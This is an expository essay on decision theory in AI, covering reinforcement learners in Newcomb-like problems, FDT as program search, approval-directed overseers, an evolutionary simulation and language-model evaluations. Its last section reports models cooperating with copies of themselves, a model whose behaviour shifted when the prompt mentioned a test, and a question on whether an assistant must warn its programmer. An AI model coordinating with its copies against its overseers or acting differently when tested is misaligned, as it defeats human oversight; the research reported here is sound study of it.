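In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries different acts, receives a numerical reward after each, and comes to favour acts that have brought high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as on its act. In one example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks better. But once cars that always drive carefully become common, other drivers learn that these cars give way and start to cut them off.

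Their version of Newcomb's problem has small payoffs. Box A holds 5, box B holds 10 or nothing, and the agent may leave its choice to chance. The predictor knows the probability *p* that the agent will take one box, but she cannot foresee the result of the draw. She fills box B with probability *p*. One-boxing is then worth 10*p* on average and two-boxing 10*p* + 5, so the policy is worth

*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*.

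| Probability of one-boxing | Average after one-boxing | Average after two-boxing | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

A method that scores whole policies could run each of these three for a thousand rounds and keep the one with the highest average, which is to take one box every time. Most earlier work on learning in such problems used methods of this kind. According to Bell and colleagues, the agent in that work usually ended up with the policy that had the highest expected value, as EDT calculates it, among those it considered.

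Bell and colleagues instead study widely used methods that score acts. The agent estimates the reward that follows each act, usually performs the act with the higher estimate, and occasionally tries the other. Suppose it starts by choosing at random. Its estimates approach 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing, so it takes both boxes more often. The predictor then fills box B less often and both estimates fall, but two-boxing stays 5 ahead. The agent ends up taking both boxes every time and getting 5, when it could have had 10 by always one-boxing.

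During training, the agent occasionally chooses an act at random. The predictor cannot foresee these choices, so each one works like a randomised experiment that measures how much an act adds to the agent's reward when the contents of the box do not depend on it. CDT recommends the same comparison, but the agent can make it without any concept of causation.

The result changes if the predictor forecasts the act itself. Suppose she is right 99% of the time about what the agent will do in each round. One-boxing then has the higher average payoff, so a method that scores acts favours it. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) found that basic reinforcement learners in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma learned the choice with the highest expected utility. They suggested that developers who want different behaviour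 look to CDT for other techniques.

Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI. A program can at least choose pseudo-randomly, and someone with its source code may be able to work out its probabilities. A developer therefore needs to know both the learning method and what the predictor can see to tell whether he will get a one-boxer.

### Learning that never settles

Bell and colleagues prove a general limitation of methods that score acts. If an agent's estimates become accurate and it almost always chooses the act with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy. A policy is ratifiable if every act it might select is the best one available, given that the agent follows that policy. If some other act were better, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the agent would change its policy. In their Newcomb example, the only ratifiable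 policy is to take both boxes every time.

The absent-minded driver's best plan passed a similar test because the driver allowed for being at either junction. An agent that scores acts does not allow for being part of the predictor's forecast, so the best policy fails the test here. But one-boxing can last if the agent stops experimenting, because an agent that never tries taking both boxes will not discover the extra 5.

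Some agents never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, surviving is worth 10 and dying nothing, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a fair coin. A common kind of learner can never follow that policy, because it picks the city with the higher estimated value in all but a shrinking fraction of trials. If it favours Damascus, Death goes there too, until the estimate for Damascus falls below the one for Aleppo and the learner switches.

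Another common kind of learner is more likely to choose acts with higher estimated value, and its choices become less random over time. Bell and colleagues tested it on a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5, so the best policy is to go there with probability 2/3. In simulations, the learner reliably found this policy if its randomness declined slowly enough.

Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the agent. The agent received 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. Learners that chose the move with the highest estimated value in all but 1% of trials kept switching moves, at longer and longer intervals. The researchers believe such learners never settle in this game, but they have not proved it.

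Bell and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the difficulty in these examples. They expect most real situations to depend only partly on the agent's policy, and think the most realistic approach is to extend existing methods to detect and correct such failures.

### FDT as a search over programs

In June 2026, a defender of FDT proposed an extreme version of scoring whole policies. The definition treats the environment as a program, Env, which takes a policy as input, runs it wherever the situation requires, and returns a utility. The agent should have the policy that maximizes Env(Policy) among all programs that could serve as policies.

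In the prisoner's dilemma between twins, Env runs the policy twice, once for each twin. The defender's payoffs are 10 if both cooperate, −5 if both defect, 20 for defecting alone and −20 for cooperating alone. If the policy always returns the same move, the twins either both cooperate or both defect, so the search selects cooperation. In Newcomb's problem, Env runs the policy once to make the forecast and again to make the choice. The search tries one program after another, so nobody has to imagine a mathematical function returning something other than what it does return.

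To represent CDT in this framework, one adds a line to Env that overwrites the agent's choice after the forecast. The defender compares this to a cosmic ray that flips a bit in a one-boxer's hardware and makes it take both boxes, so it gets the money in both. On this account, CDT is correct if agents can make such unforeseen changes at run time, and FDT is correct if only the policy can be chosen.

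The definition states the programmer's problem exactly, but this diagnosis of CDT is doubtful. A follower of CDT expects the predictor to have foreseen that he would take both boxes, and he still prefers $1,000 to nothing. He compares his options by imagining a different act with the same forecast, but he need not believe that this combination is likely.

Someone also has to write Env. If a predictor bases her forecast on a gene that is correlated with one-boxing, whoever writes Env must decide whether that forecast counts as a run of the agent's policy. This is much like FDT's unsolved problem of determining what depends on a function's output. Searching through every policy is also usually impossible, since there may be infinitely many. A developer can approximate the search by training, but only if the training method scores policies and the predictor in the training environment responds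 to them as she will after deployment.

### When an overseer assigns the reward

A developer may also let a person or another program judge each act. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from such an overseer, who estimates how much utility the agent has achieved by the designer's standards. The agent may use one decision theory to pursue the score while the overseer uses another to calculate it.

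Suppose a predictor is right 90% of the time in the opaque Newcomb problem, and the overseer sees how much money the agent collected. The agent's own decision theory then determines what it does. The overseer's theory makes no difference, because CDT and EDT agree about the value of money she has already counted.

Now suppose the money goes towards something the designer values, and the overseer learns only which boxes the agent took. If the overseer uses EDT, she scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. If she uses CDT, she scores two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever probability she assigns to a full box. The agent's act causes its score, so the agent chooses the act the overseer rates higher, whether it follows EDT or CDT.

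| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | If the overseer uses CDT | If the overseer uses EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | CDT | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |
| The money | EDT | One-boxes | One-boxes |
| Only the act | CDT | Two-boxes | One-boxes |
| Only the act | EDT | Two-boxes | One-boxes |

Once the agent has acted, even an overseer who accepts CDT agrees that a one-boxer has probably earned more, since the act is evidence about what is in the box. If she uses her honest estimate of the agent's earnings as the score, the agent will learn to take one box, which she considers irrational. To train a two-boxer, she has to give scores that differ from her best estimates.

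Oesterheld concludes that a developer who wants the overseer's judgement to prevail should have the overseer assign the score before seeing the results. The score will then be less accurate, which may slow learning. If the overseer uses both the act and its results, the developer should make sure that the overseer and the agent follow the same decision theory. Oesterheld does not model the learning process, and he leaves open which theory describes existing reinforcement learners. Bell and colleagues' results suggest that no single theory does, because an agent that scores acts can learn either answer to Newcomb's problem.

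### An evolutionary simulation

Evolution can also select a policy without a programmer. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated populations in which high-scoring agents tended to multiply and low-scoring agents tended to die. In each generation, 1% of the population reproduced, 1% died, and 0.1% took on a random type.

The first game was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. A third of the 10,000 agents followed FDT, a third always cooperated, and a third always defected. The defectors stood in for followers of CDT, who would always defect in this game. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. Under FDT, an agent should at first cooperate only if the signal indicates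 another FDT agent.

In the first generation, the expected payoff was 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. FDT agents came to dominate the population. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they always defected and spread no faster than the defectors. At about 65%, they eventually took over. They also overcame a large initial majority of defectors, but not when Topper turned off the random changes of type. The ratio then stayed at about nine to one.

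In a transparent Newcomb problem with 1,000 in one box and up to 10,000 in the other, the predictor was right 99% of the time. FDT agents averaged 9,910 and soon took over from CDT agents, which averaged 1,100.

In the last game, each agent tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, on a scale from 0 to 100. FDT agents assumed that all other FDT agents would guess the same number as they did, while CDT agents ignored one another. With equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and random guessers, the FDT guess of 21.05 was exactly right on average, and the CDT guess of 23.68 was too high. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Topper concedes that this treatment of CDT is shallow, because an agent can model others like itself without thinking that it influences them.

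Topper left EDT out because of its "problems and unpopularity", so the simulation cannot show that FDT does better than both CDT and EDT. An EDT agent would probably have done as well as an FDT agent in the prisoner's dilemma, and as badly as a CDT agent when the boxes were transparent.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) could have predicted the takeover in the simulation, so the result does less than Topper hoped to dissolve the question of what it means to be rational. An agent has its type before anyone reads it, so selection favours the type a programmer would choose before the forecast. A simple program that cooperated whenever it received the right signal would have spread just as well without calculating anything.

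### What tests of language models measure

A language model can state a view about Newcomb's problem as well as choose in it. In 2024, Oesterheld and other researchers released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some of the questions test a model's attitudes by checking which theory's answer it gives where the theories disagree. More capable models tended to give EDT's answer more often. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7.

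Such scores need careful reading. In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post about the model's published documentation, Cooper examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT and set aside 16 that she considered confounded. In one of these, a programmer, Alice, asks her AI assistant whether it has any concerns about a learning program. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that acts more in line with CDT than with EDT. When asked whether the assistant must warn Alice, Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could also think that the assistant has no such duty.

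Cooper thinks EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of the remaining 17 questions, so the model's departures from EDT on those 13 are not evidence that it favours FDT. FDT and a version of EDT that updates on what it observes give different answers to only two of the 17.

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity and never at 100%, but this drop disappeared when the prompt attributed the similarity score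 to a test. The researchers took only ten samples for each decision, so the cooperation rates are rough.

Kundu and colleagues model the common pattern by supposing that if one player departs from a shared strategy, the other makes the same change with probability *b*. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation is worth 3, mutual defection 1 and defecting alone 5, a player who switches from cooperation to defection expects *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 5 = 5 − 4*b*. This is no better than 3 if *b* is at least one half. Checking whether a player gains by switching is the ordinary test for a Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0, and the players are in effect exact copies when *b* is 1.

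The models' written reasoning often fitted this description. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the reasoning and found that the players mostly appealed to their own payoffs and rarely to their combined payoff. Arguments like Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as the similarity score rose. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence, and so defected as CDT recommends.

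But many of the models also cooperated when the score meant nothing. In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told them that it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Of the five models in this experiment, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally treated such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Under EDT, matching die rolls are no reason to cooperate. A model that cooperates whether or not the score is meaningful may be responding to the word "similarity" rather than to evidence about what the other player will do.

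Models also tended to rate one another as highly similar after reading each other's answers and explanations. On expert-level academic questions, these ratings were far higher than the rate at which their answers agreed. A developer who hopes copies of his model will cooperate therefore has to check whether the model can recognise a copy, as well as which decision theory it seems to favour.

Kundu and colleagues do not claim to have settled whether similarity is a good reason to cooperate. They note that a causal decision theorist who regards similarity as mere correlation will defect at any similarity score. More capable models tend more towards EDT, but they learn from overlapping data, so their answers should not be counted as independent expert opinions. Further training could also change those answers without adding any argument for or against EDT.
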